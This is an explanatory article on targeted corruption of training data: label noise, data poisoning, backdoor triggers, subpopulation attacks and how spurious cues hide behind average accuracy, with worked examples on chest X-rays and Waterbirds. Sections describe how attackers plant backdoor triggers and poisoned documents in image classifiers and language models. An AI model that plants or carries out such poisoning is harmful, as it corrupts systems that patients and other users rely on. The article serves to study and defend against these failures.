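# Targeted corruption of training data and the spurious correlations it causes

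## What counts as targeted corruption of training data?

Targeted corruption of training data is damage to one part of the data a machine-learning model learns from, such as a class, a group of people, a topic or a handful of examples. The damaged part may contain wrong labels, altered or missing inputs, or planted documents. Some corruption is accidental, as when a software fault loses the records of one kind of patient, and some is carried out by attackers, which security researchers call data poisoning. A model trained on such data can keep most of its accuracy but perform badly on the affected people or topics. It can also learn to base its answers on an irrelevant detail that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data.

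### Examples, labels and average loss

Most of the research concerns supervised learning, in which a developer gives a training algorithm inputs paired with the right answers. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) calls each pair an example and its answer the label. When the labels are categories, the task is called classification and the categories are called classes. For a model that classifies chest X-rays, for example, each input is an image and its label might be "pneumonia" or "healthy".

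Training is a search among candidate models for one that agrees with the labels. The search needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average over $m$ training examples is

$$\hat R(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\{h(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

Here $h$ is a candidate model, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its recorded label, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Picking the model with the smallest average is called empirical risk minimisation. Training a neural network also minimises an average, but of a smoother loss that penalises the model for giving the recorded label a low probability. The formula uses the recorded label, which may be wrong, and weights every example equally.

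Wrong labels do little harm if they occur at random. Suppose there are two classes and each label is flipped with the same probability $\eta$, below one half. A model whose true error rate is $R$ then disagrees with the recorded labels at the rate $\eta+(1-2\eta)R$. This rate rises with $R$, so a model with a lower true error rate also disagrees less with the recorded labels. Diochnos explains that minimising average loss can still work under random noise, given enough data, because the noise preserves this ranking of models.

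The ranking can reverse when the errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose a group makes up 2 percent of the data and 60 percent of its labels are wrong, while all other labels are right. Only 1.2 percent of all labels are then wrong, and a perfect model's predictions differ from those labels. A model that gets the whole group backwards and everything else right differs from only 0.8 percent of the labels, so training favors it, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help. If the same number of errors were scattered over the whole dataset, training would strongly favor the perfect model, because it would differ from 1.2 percent of the labels and the other model from about 3.2 percent.

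An older theorem by Kearns and Li, which Diochnos proves again, covers the extreme case, where an adversary targets a single rare input. The adversary may replace a share $\eta$ of the examples, and replaces each one with a copy of that input carrying the wrong label. If the input makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean data, then at $\eta=\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ it appears equally often with either label, and no algorithm can tell which label is right, however many examples it receives. For an input that makes up 1 percent of the clean data, corrupting slightly less than 1 percent of the examples is enough.

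### Forms of corruption

The simplest form of corruption is a false label on an intact input. Annotator mistakes, faulty labelling software and failed sensors can all produce false labels by accident. When an attacker supplies them on purpose, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls it label flipping.

An added mark can do harm even when every label is correct. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a small pattern, such as a yellow square in the corner, to a few training images of one class, such as handwritten zeros. The images still showed zeros and were still labeled "zero". Equipment and staff leave similar marks accidentally. The approach suits attackers because they often control the inputs but not the labels. NIST points out, for example, that anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software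 labels it. Poisoning without control over the labels is usually called clean-label poisoning.

Inputs can also be degraded or incomplete, which may lead to errors in the labels. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) reports that label errors caused by pixelated or noisy images are biased towards particular classes, and that this bias grows as the images get worse. Missing data in tables can be just as uneven. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical loan dataset in which repayment information is missing with 95 percent probability for rejected minority applicants and complete for everyone else. In another example, a computer error in a gynaecological ward removes some female patients from a medical dataset. Their software searches for the pattern of gaps or errors that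 hurts a model most, within limits the user considers realistic, and an attacker would want much the same information.

For language models, targeted corruption can also take the form of false documents. Developers train these models first on large collections of web text, which need no separate labels because the model learns to predict the text itself, and later on smaller sets of instructions paired with example responses. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) considers attackers at both stages, who might alter public web pages or infiltrate the contractors that write the later material. A web page that contains an honest mistake enters the training data the same way as one altered by an attacker.

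Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by who picks the damaged examples. A poisoner can make a limited number of changes and chooses where to make them. Under noise, a random process decides which examples can be damaged. The distinction is useful for proofs, but accidental errors are not necessarily spread evenly. In the framework of Zhu and colleagues, an accidental error occurs whenever a record meets some condition, such as "minority applicant and rejected", and such a condition singles out a group as precisely as an attacker could. The training algorithm receives only the resulting data, whether or not the damage was deliberate. Intent does affect how well the damage is hidden and whether whoever caused it will adapt to a defence.

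### Core features, cues and spurious correlations

A hypothetical hospital collects 10,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 of them from patients with pneumonia. The ward for severe cases has its own portable scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of every image. This scanner took the X-rays of 900 of the sick patients and none of the healthy ones.

The cloudy patches in the lung are the core feature, the property of the image that determines the right answer. The mark is a cue, or spurious feature, which goes with the answer in this dataset but does not determine it. The link between the mark and the answer is a spurious correlation, and the term also covers that link once a model has learned it. A model that ignored the lungs and applied the rule "mark means pneumonia" would be right on 9,900 of the 10,000 images, missing only the 100 sick patients without a mark. If the hospital then moved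 the portable scanner to the general ward, the model would label every healthy patient scanned with it as sick.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, formalise this by sorting examples into groups by both label and cue. The hospital has four possible groups, and one of them, healthy patients with a mark, is empty. Without these counterexamples, the model is never penalised for applying the false rule to a marked image in training. Average loss does not measure which feature a model uses, and Ye and colleagues note that training will favour a strongly correlated cue if it is easier to learn than the core feature, as a printed mark is compared with a cloudy lung.

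"Corruption" is harder to define than this example suggests. *DDB* (2025) uses a well-known collection of celebrity photographs, in which the task is to recognise blond hair and most of the blond people are women with long hair. The collection has too few counterexamples, such as blond men, even if every photograph is genuine and undamaged. Whether to call this missing data or an unbalanced sample is partly a matter of taste. Either way, a model trained on the collection can learn a false link, such as one between blond hair and being a woman.

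The word "spurious" also has several meanings. In statistics it describes a correlation without causation, which arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on causal definitions. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not hold on new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it would harm someone. A correlation can be spurious by one definition and not by another. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon governs both, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a forecaster could use one to predict the other quite reliably.

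The scanner mark fails all four tests. Bell and Wang recount a similar real case, in which a pneumonia model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The most important test for the hospital is whether the link holds on new patients, since that decides who gets a wrong diagnosis.

### Four aims of poisoning

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make a model useless by lowering its accuracy on everything. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed that crafted training examples could significantly raise the test error of support vector machines, a kind of classifier popular at the time. Earlier attacks on spam filters used spam filled with words from legitimate mail, so that the filters began to block legitimate mail too. NIST observes that standard performance metrics usually reveal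 the damage from availability attacks because it is everywhere.

A targeted attack aims at a few inputs the attacker chose beforehand, such as a particular patient's X-ray, and leaves the rest alone.

A backdoor links a rare cue, called the trigger, to a behaviour the attacker chooses. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it. A backdoor is in effect a spurious correlation that the attacker creates deliberately. The attacker has to corrupt the training and also add the trigger to the input when the model is in use.

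The remaining aim is to harm a group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced this attack as subpopulation data poisoning. An attacker might make an X-ray model miss pneumonia in patients over eighty, including patients the attacker has never heard of, while it reads everyone else's images as well as before.

| Aim | Where the attacker wants errors | What the attacker wants left intact | Must the attacker alter inputs at the time of use? |
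|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | All inputs | Nothing | No |
| Targeted | A few inputs chosen in advance | All other inputs | No |
| Backdoor | Any input that carries the trigger | Inputs without the trigger | Yes |
| Group | All members of a group, seen or unseen | Everything outside the group | No |

Other sources classify these attacks differently. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses only two categories, availability and integrity, and puts backdoors under integrity. NIST discusses group attacks under targeted poisoning, and *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. The four-way division is more useful for identifying who is harmed.

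Jagielski and colleagues use a filter function $F$ to show that group attacks fall between targeted and availability attacks. $F$ returns 1 if an input belongs to the group under attack and 0 otherwise. An attack is targeted if $F$ returns 1 for only one X-ray, and it is an availability attack if $F$ returns 1 for every possible X-ray. Backdoor attacks do not fit on this scale because they depend on a change to the input, not on which inputs occur naturally.

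The filter can select a group that nobody has named. Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to each other by some measure of distance. The measure can be as crude as whether records share an entry for age or race. It can also be closeness in a neural network's internal representation, in which case a clustering program finds the groups and nobody has to label them.

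### Target damage and collateral damage

A group attack succeeds if it does much harm inside the group and little outside, so measuring it takes two numbers. Write $h_{\text{clean}}$ for the model that results from the clean training data, and $h_{\text{pois}}$ for the model that the same training algorithm produces once the attacker has added poisoned examples. The definitions that Jagielski and colleagues give then amount to

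$$\text{Target}=\Pr\big[h_{\text{pois}}(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1\big]-\Pr\big[h_{\text{clean}}(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1\big]$$

$$\text{Collateral}=\Pr\big[h_{\text{pois}}(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=0\big]-\Pr\big[h_{\text{clean}}(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=0\big]$$

Here $\Pr$ is the probability of an error on an input $x$ with true label $y$, and the vertical bar means "given that". Target damage is the change in the error rate on inputs in the group, and collateral damage is the change on inputs outside it. Both are net changes, because an input that the clean model got wrong and the poisoned model gets right cancels out a new error on another input.

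Suppose the X-ray hospital tests two models on 10,000 new images, 200 of them from patients over eighty. One model learned from clean data and the other from data that an attacker had poisoned to cause errors on this age group.

| | Images | Errors, clean model | Errors, poisoned model | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over eighty | 200 | 20 (10%) | 120 (60%) | +50 points (target damage 0.50) |
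| Everyone else | 9,800 | 392 (4%) | 441 (4.5%) | +0.5 points (collateral damage 0.005) |

The definitions also apply to accidental corruption if $h_{\text{pois}}$ stands for a model trained on the accidentally corrupted dataset. They require a clean model for comparison and a clean test set, meaning test data free of the same corruption. A researcher running an experiment has both, but a real hospital may not. Without a clean test set, a model that has learned false labels will look accurate because the test labels are false in the same way.

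In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) take a similar pair of measurements for language models, which write text instead of choosing a class. They poison the training data for one kind of task, such as writing poems, so that the model includes a planted name or place in its answers. They then count how often the planted content appears in that task and how often it appears in other tasks.

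If the targeted group makes up a share $\gamma$ of the test data, overall error changes by $\gamma\cdot\text{Target}+(1-\gamma)\cdot\text{Collateral}$. In the hospital's case, $\gamma=0.02$ and overall error rises by 0.0149. Overall accuracy falls from 95.9 to 94.4 percent, while the model now misreads six in ten of the oldest patients' X-rays.

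## Why can a model pass its tests while failing one group?

In the hospital example, the error rate for patients over eighty rose by 50 points while overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. If the group were smaller, the drop in overall accuracy could be too small to notice. The failure can also go unnoticed because the test data contain the same corruption as the training data, or because nobody recorded who belongs to the group.

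### How averages hide small groups

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the test set, and the model is right about a fraction $A_g$ of its members, then overall accuracy is

$$A=\sum_g \pi_g A_g$$

Suppose a model scores 90 percent both on a test set of 10,000 items and on a group of 50 items within it. Corrupted training data then lowers its accuracy on the group to 40 percent and changes nothing else. The model gets 20 of the 50 items right instead of 45, so it answers 25 fewer of the 10,000 items correctly.

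| | Items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall | Standard error before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 90% | 89.75% | 0.25 points | 0.3 points |
| Group | 50 | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 4.2 points |

The last column gives the standard error, which is how much a score typically varies from one test sample to another of the same kind. For accuracy $A$ on $n$ independent items, it is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. The overall score fell by less than its standard error, so the fall could easily be chance. The group's own score has a much larger standard error, 4.2 points before the fall and 6.9 after it, but a fall of 50 points is still far too large to be chance.

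A test set of 100,000 items with the same proportions would have a standard error of about 0.1 points, so a fall of 0.25 points would stand out. But the overall score still wouldn't show that the whole fall came from one group. Comparing the two models item by item on the same test set is more sensitive, because both are tested on the same easy and hard items. But this requires a model trained on clean data, and retraining a neural network usually changes some of its answers even without corruption.

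### Worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

The usual remedy is to score each group separately and report the lowest result, $\min_g A_g$, called worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset, now a standard benchmark for it. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the cue.

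In the training data, 95 percent of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, give the number of training images in each of the four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on these images. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so comparing the groups' accuracy on the training data would have shown no difference between them. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3 percent on average but 60.0 percent for the worst group. A large network can memorise a few exceptions and still rely on the background when it sees a new bird.

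Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. In the Waterbirds test set, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, which makes the rare groups large enough to measure. But Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data when they computed the average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of that data, so a model could misclassify all of them in the test set and still score 98.8 percent.

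Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on half of the training images, which included only 28 waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy was 81.08 percent, but its accuracy on one group was 34.41 percent, lower than the about 50 percent expected from random guessing. The average is lower than the one from 2019 partly because the model had less data, and probably also because they did not reweight the balanced test set.

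Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, but similar gaps appear in real photographs, text and medical images. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 47 points on chest X-rays but less than 2 points on GRACE, a registry of heart patients. A high average therefore does not always conceal a failing group.

| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
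|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Recognise blond hair in photographs | 94.8% | 41.1% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether two sentences agree or contradict | 82.5% | 65.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CivilComments | Recognise toxic online comments | 88.0% | 53.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CheXpert | Classify chest X-rays | 88.6% | 41.7% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| GRACE | Make predictions from heart patients' records | 95.1% | 93.3% | Gourabathina and colleagues |

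### Test sets that share the corruption

Developers often make a test set by setting aside a random part of their data. If the hospital did this with its 10,000 X-rays, the portable scanner's mark would be correlated with pneumonia in the test images too, and the rule "mark means pneumonia" would be right on about 99 percent of them. Scoring the few sick patients without a mark separately would reveal that the model relies on this rule. But the test set would contain no healthy patients with a mark, whom the model will misdiagnose once the scanner moves to the general ward.

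*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) measured how much such a test can overstate a model's performance. The researchers trained models on four datasets in which a cue was correlated with the label, then tested them on data with and without that correlation. They measured performance by AUROC (also called AUC), the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The models' AUROC was 0.10 to 0.25 lower on the data without the correlation.

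Wrong labels in the test set can make a bad model look better than a good one. Suppose the test set includes 200 patients from one group, 100 of whom are sick, but a clinic recorded the 25 mildest cases as healthy. A model that has learned to repeat the clinic's mistake matches every label and scores 100 percent on this group, while a model that diagnoses all 200 patients correctly scores 87.5 percent.

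*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) objects that a well-known study of missed diagnoses in chest X-ray models drew its test images at random from the same data as its training images. Biased labels might therefore make an unfair model show no difference between groups, or a fair model show one. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes one way that biased labels arise. When doctors do not test a patient for a disease, the dataset may record the patient as not having it. If doctors test one group less readily than another, more of that group's sick patients are labeled healthy.

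The errors can also be concentrated in one topic. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49 percent of all questions contained errors, but found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they analysed. A model's virology score on the original exam is therefore a poor measure of what it knows about viruses.

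Researchers can measure the harm directly when they have clean test data. For *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabeled 25 percent of one group's sick patients as healthy, trained ten models on the altered data and ten on the original, and tested all of them on clean labels. The false labels did significant harm only when a classifier could easily tell a patient's group from the image. Otherwise, the models mostly learned the right rule from the other group, whose patients were labeled correctly.

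Clean labels are expensive, and the alternatives are limited. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) resampled the test patients so that the groups were alike in age and disease rates. This corrects an unbalanced sample but leaves false labels in place, and Bernhardt and colleagues think that relabeling the images may be the only way to fix those. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) gives slightly more reason for hope. When a model can tell the groups apart, false labels in one group mostly affect that group, so a well-chosen comparison between groups may sometimes reveal the problem even without a clean test set. For instance, a developer without any labels can compare how often the model flags patients in each group, although a low rate might only mean that the group is healthier.

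### Groups that nobody recorded

A developer cannot score a group separately without knowing who is in it. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, notes that most institutions lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to provide it, or their records are inconsistent.

The failing group may not be demographic. Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024), in *ViG-Bias*, give the example of a face recognition system that fails on people with glasses because its training data included too few of them. Scores broken down by sex, age and ethnicity might not reveal this. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a medical version called hidden stratification, in which a model is accurate on a disease overall but consistently misses a rare, aggressive subtype. Other groups become relevant only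 after a model is in use. Gourabathina and colleagues note that new variants and vaccination repeatedly changed which groups of COVID-19 patients mattered.

Even complete records can mislead if developers check only one attribute at a time. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of young men, young women, old men and old women, and a model scores 100 percent on young women and old men but 80 percent on the other two groups. Its accuracy is 90 percent for men, women, the young and the old. Checking each combination of attributes exposes the difference, but the number of groups multiplies with every attribute added. *meval* (2025), which presents software for this kind of analysis, warns that some groups will be very small.

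Unrecorded groups can have larger accuracy gaps than recorded ones. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested models that look for an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and used software to search for groups on which the models did badly. One group found this way had an accuracy gap of 26 points. Among the recorded demographic groups, Black patients had the largest disparity, with accuracy 3 points below average. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a search for bad results will turn up some by chance, but the difference is large.

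Missing group labels also limit what developers can do about the problem. Sagawa and colleagues proposed training a model to minimise the loss on its worst-performing group instead of the average loss, which requires a list of groups. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one group whose omission from the list makes this method useless or potentially harmful. Either ordinary training does just as well on the listed groups, or the method can do worse than ordinary training on the omitted group.

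### Ranking scores and decision thresholds

Many medical studies report the AUROC instead of accuracy. The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, but a hospital has to choose a threshold and treat everyone above it as sick. Suppose a model gives every healthy patient in group A a score of 0.2 and every sick one 0.6, while in group B the scores are 0.5 and 0.9. The AUROC is a perfect 1 in each group and in the two combined. But with a threshold of 0.4, the model classifies everyone in group A correctly and calls every healthy patient in group B sick.

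A milder version of this is common in practice. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between race groups. But with the same threshold for every group, false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease at the first hospital and 6 at the second. Some of this difference may come from wrong labels, because a correct diagnosis counts as a false alarm if the record wrongly lists the patient as healthy.

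The same weakness can hide an attack. In the chest X-ray poisoning experiments in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), missed diagnoses among women rose significantly, but AUROC for women did not change significantly.

The AUROC is still useful alongside error rates because it helps identify the remedy. Lotfinia and colleagues explain that a better model is needed if the model ranks a group's patients badly, but a different threshold may be enough if the difference appears only at the threshold. Overall accuracy is the least informative of these measures about a small group, because it combines all groups and doesn't separate missed diagnoses from false alarms.

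### What reporting by group costs

Someone first has to label the groups. Marani and colleagues note that assigning a group to every entry in a dataset can make annotation substantially more expensive.

Reliable comparisons between groups also need many people. By the usual formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 90 and 85 percent accuracy takes about 680 people per group. Comparing rates of missed diagnoses takes more, because only sick patients count towards those rates. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested fairness audits on synthetic patient records. They warn that an audit may miss a difference because a group was too small, and that its output then looks the same as if there were no difference.

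Real datasets are often too small to show how well a model works for each group. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a study of heart ultrasound, reports a 95 percent confidence interval 21.1 points wide for white patients and intervals 66.6 to 100 points wide for other groups. An interval of 100 points gives no information. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for survey respondents, warns that a group of thirty people cannot support a strong claim in either direction.

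*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a model rejects half of all loan applicants, it will reject everyone in a group of four by chance 6.25 percent of the time. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so even four rejections out of four would not be statistically significant. Tests on small groups can detect a collapse like the fall from 90 to 40 percent, but they can't rule out moderate harm.

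Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a model is truly 90 percent accurate on ten groups of 50 people each, the worst group will score about 83 percent on average by chance. Tomar ignored groups with fewer than 25 people in audits of models trained on US census survey data, but rerunning an audit with a different random seed still changed which group came out worst 58 percent of the time. A useful report therefore gives each group's size and margin of error.

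An evaluation should report each group's accuracy as well as the gap between groups, because a developer can close the gap by making the model worse for everyone. Tomar found that a common method, which adjusts each group's threshold to equalise error rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst group.

Collecting group labels can reduce people's privacy, since it can mean storing their race, religion or health. Members of small groups are already more exposed to privacy attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. On Waterbirds, the attack identified 31 percent of the training images in the smallest group when set to wrongly flag about 3 percent of images from outside the training data. At the same setting, it identified only 3 percent in a large group, no better than chance.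 Training methods that raised worst-group accuracy did not consistently reduce this exposure.

Differences in group scores can be misleading. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform differently on different groups, because the groups themselves differ. For example, if one group has more borderline cases, any model will make more mistakes on it. They suggest also comparing groups after weighting the data to make the cases alike, but warn that this can hide errors caused by a badly fitted model. When the data are a biased sample of the population, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless researchers know how the bias arose. Target damage largely avoids the problem of natural differences between groups because it compares the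 same group's error rate under two models.

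## How few corrupted examples teach a false cue, and why?

A neural network can learn a false cue from a handful of marked images. In the most sensitive experiments, one to three images in a training set of 50,000 or more had a measurable effect, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The network needs more marked images if the cue is faint, or if it could easily classify those images without the cue. Counterexamples can stop a network from relying on a cue, but the training data often contains none for a rare cue.

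### Marking a few images of one class

Yang and colleagues used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They added a pattern to randomly chosen training images of one class, such as zeros or airplanes, without changing the labels. They marked from 0 to 5,000 images for MNIST and Fashion and from 0 to 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They tried seven patterns: three small ones, such as a yellow square in the corner; three sheets of random noise that covered the whole image at different strengths; and one that resembled the digit one.

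To find out whether a network had learned the false link, they gave it each test image with and without the pattern. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to the marked class $c$ for image $x$, and let $\tilde x$ be the same image with the pattern added. The spurious score is the share of test images on which the pattern raises that probability by more than a threshold $\epsilon$:

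$$\text{Spurious score}=\Pr_x\big[f_c(\tilde x)-f_c(x)>\epsilon\big]$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is 0.1 because each dataset has ten classes. A score of 0.4 would mean the pattern raises the probability the network assigns to "zero" by more than 10 percentage points on 40 percent of test images. An increase from 1 to 15 percent counts, so the score can rise before the network changes any answers.

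The strongest noise pattern had the largest effect. Three marked images raised the spurious score significantly compared with none, for both classes tested in each of the three collections. In some cases, one image was enough.

| Dataset | Training images | Three images as a share | Largest number marked | Accuracy on clean test images, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.005% | 5,000 (8.3%) | 97.6% to 98.3% |
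| Fashion | 60,000 | 0.005% | 5,000 (8.3%) | 85.9% to 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.006% | 1,000 (2%) | 87.6% to 89.3% |

The accuracy ranges cover every pattern, every number of marked images and five random seeds for each setting. On CIFAR-10, the best and worst networks were only 1.7 points apart.

It took more images to change the networks' answers. Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from all the other classes and measured accuracy on those. The strongest pattern lowered this accuracy even for networks that had never encountered it in training, simply because it obscures the image. Accuracy began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images, which is 0.017 to 0.17 percent of 60,000. (The percentages printed in the paper are smaller and do not match its counts.)

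The figure of one to three images also depends on the pattern. The more a pattern changed the pixels, the more easily networks learned it (correlations of 0.84 to 0.98). With one of the small corner patterns, only simple fully connected networks learned the link from fewer than 100 images. A small convolutional network, a type designed for images, needed slightly more, and the deeper networks used for CIFAR-10 did not learn it. VGG16, with 134 million weights, was slightly less affected than a ResNet with 270,000, so larger networks were not always more vulnerable.

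Networks can also learn natural cues from few examples, though less reliably. Yang and colleagues used NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by object and by setting, such as autumn, grass or water. They removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few photographs of a single class in that setting, such as airplanes in autumn. A network that had learned "autumn means airplane" would mistake a bear in autumn for an airplane. Ten photographs, roughly 0.03 percent of the original training set of about 39,000, significantly increased such mistakes in five of nine trials. When the setting was dim light or grass, 100 photographs were enough in every trial.

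The same paper also recounts an accidental case from earlier research. A face recognition dataset contained a photograph of Tony Blair in front of a pink background, and the model trained on it gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any photograph with a pink background.

### A model with two weights

A very simple classifier shows why rarity gives so little protection. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, and ten of them carry the portable scanner's mark. All ten are from patients with pneumonia. Logistic regression combines the evidence in each image into a score $s$ and converts the score into a probability $p$ of pneumonia:

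$$s=a\,u+b\,z,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $u$ measures how cloudy the lungs are and is negative for clear lungs, while $z$ is 1 if the image has the mark and 0 if it does not. Training adjusts the weights $a$ and $b$. The product $a\,u$ is the core score, the part of the score that comes from the lungs. After each image, the training algorithm changes the mark's weight by

$$\Delta b=\eta\,(y-p)\,z$$

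where $y$ is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps.

The 990 unmarked images have $z=0$, so they never change $b$. The ten marked images all have $y=1$, and $p$ is always below 1, so each of them raises $b$. Because no image lowers $b$, having fewer marked images only makes it rise more slowly. If the marked images have a core score of 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, ten of them take about 144 passes through the data to raise $b$ from 0 to 3. A single marked image would take ten times as long.

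Once $b$ is 3, the mark can outweigh the evidence from the lungs. Without the mark, the model assigns a healthy patient with a core score of −2 a 12 percent probability of pneumonia. Adding the mark raises the score to +1 and the probability to 73 percent. A test set from the same hospital would not reveal this error, because it would contain the same correlation.

One counterexample makes a large difference. If an eleventh marked image came from a healthy patient with a core score of −2, it would push $b$ down, and more strongly as $b$ rose. The upward and downward pushes would balance at about $b=1.3$. The model would then assign a healthy patient with the mark a 34 percent probability of pneumonia and still classify the patient correctly.

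Each upward push has size $1-p$, so it also depends on how well the model already classifies the marked image. When $b$ is 0, the push from an image with a core score of 0 is about 75 times as large as the push from one with a core score of 5. Ambiguous X-rays therefore teach the false rule much faster than obvious ones.

Something similar happens in simple neural networks, although they have no single weight for the mark. Yang and colleagues examined the weights attached to each pixel in a fully connected network trained on MNIST and found that the weights on the corner pixels grew as the number of images with a corner pattern increased.

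### Weight decay and noise

Developers often add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay or $\ell_2$ regularisation. In the two-weight model, suppose the penalty is $b^2/2$, added to the total loss, and the core score of the marked images stays at 2. With $n$ marked images and no counterexamples, $b$ stops rising when the push from the images equals the pull of the penalty:

$$\frac{n}{1+e^{2+b}}=b$$

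| Marked images | Weight on the mark | Probability of pneumonia for a healthy patient with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 83% |

The penalty keeps ten marked images from doing much harm, since the probability was already 12 percent without the mark. It is much less effective against 1,000, although this hundredfold increase in marked images raises the weight by a factor of only five or six.

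Most training software adds the penalty to the average loss instead of the total. Extra clean images then reduce the marked images' effect on the average while the penalty stays the same, so the share of marked images matters as well as their number. Experiments with poisoned documents have tested whether the number or the share matters more for language models.

Yang and colleagues analysed a slightly different model, linear regression, in which the labels are −1 and 1 and a share $\gamma$ of the positive examples carries the cue. When $\gamma$ is small, adding the cue to an input raises the model's score by approximately

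$$D\approx L\cdot\frac{\gamma S}{2+\gamma S}$$

$S$ is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the cue's squared strength divided by the variance of the noise in the same part of the input. $L$ is how far the core feature alone falls short of the target score, and is zero if the core feature predicts the labels perfectly.

The effect reaches half its maximum when $\gamma$, the share of positive examples that carry the cue, is $2/S$, where $S$ is the cue's signal-to-noise ratio. That share is 0.4 percent for a clear cue with a ratio of 500 and about 20 percent for a faint cue with a ratio of 10. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition at a share of zero. The curve is actually continuous unless the cue is free of noise and there is no penalty, but for a clear cue most of the rise happens at very small shares.

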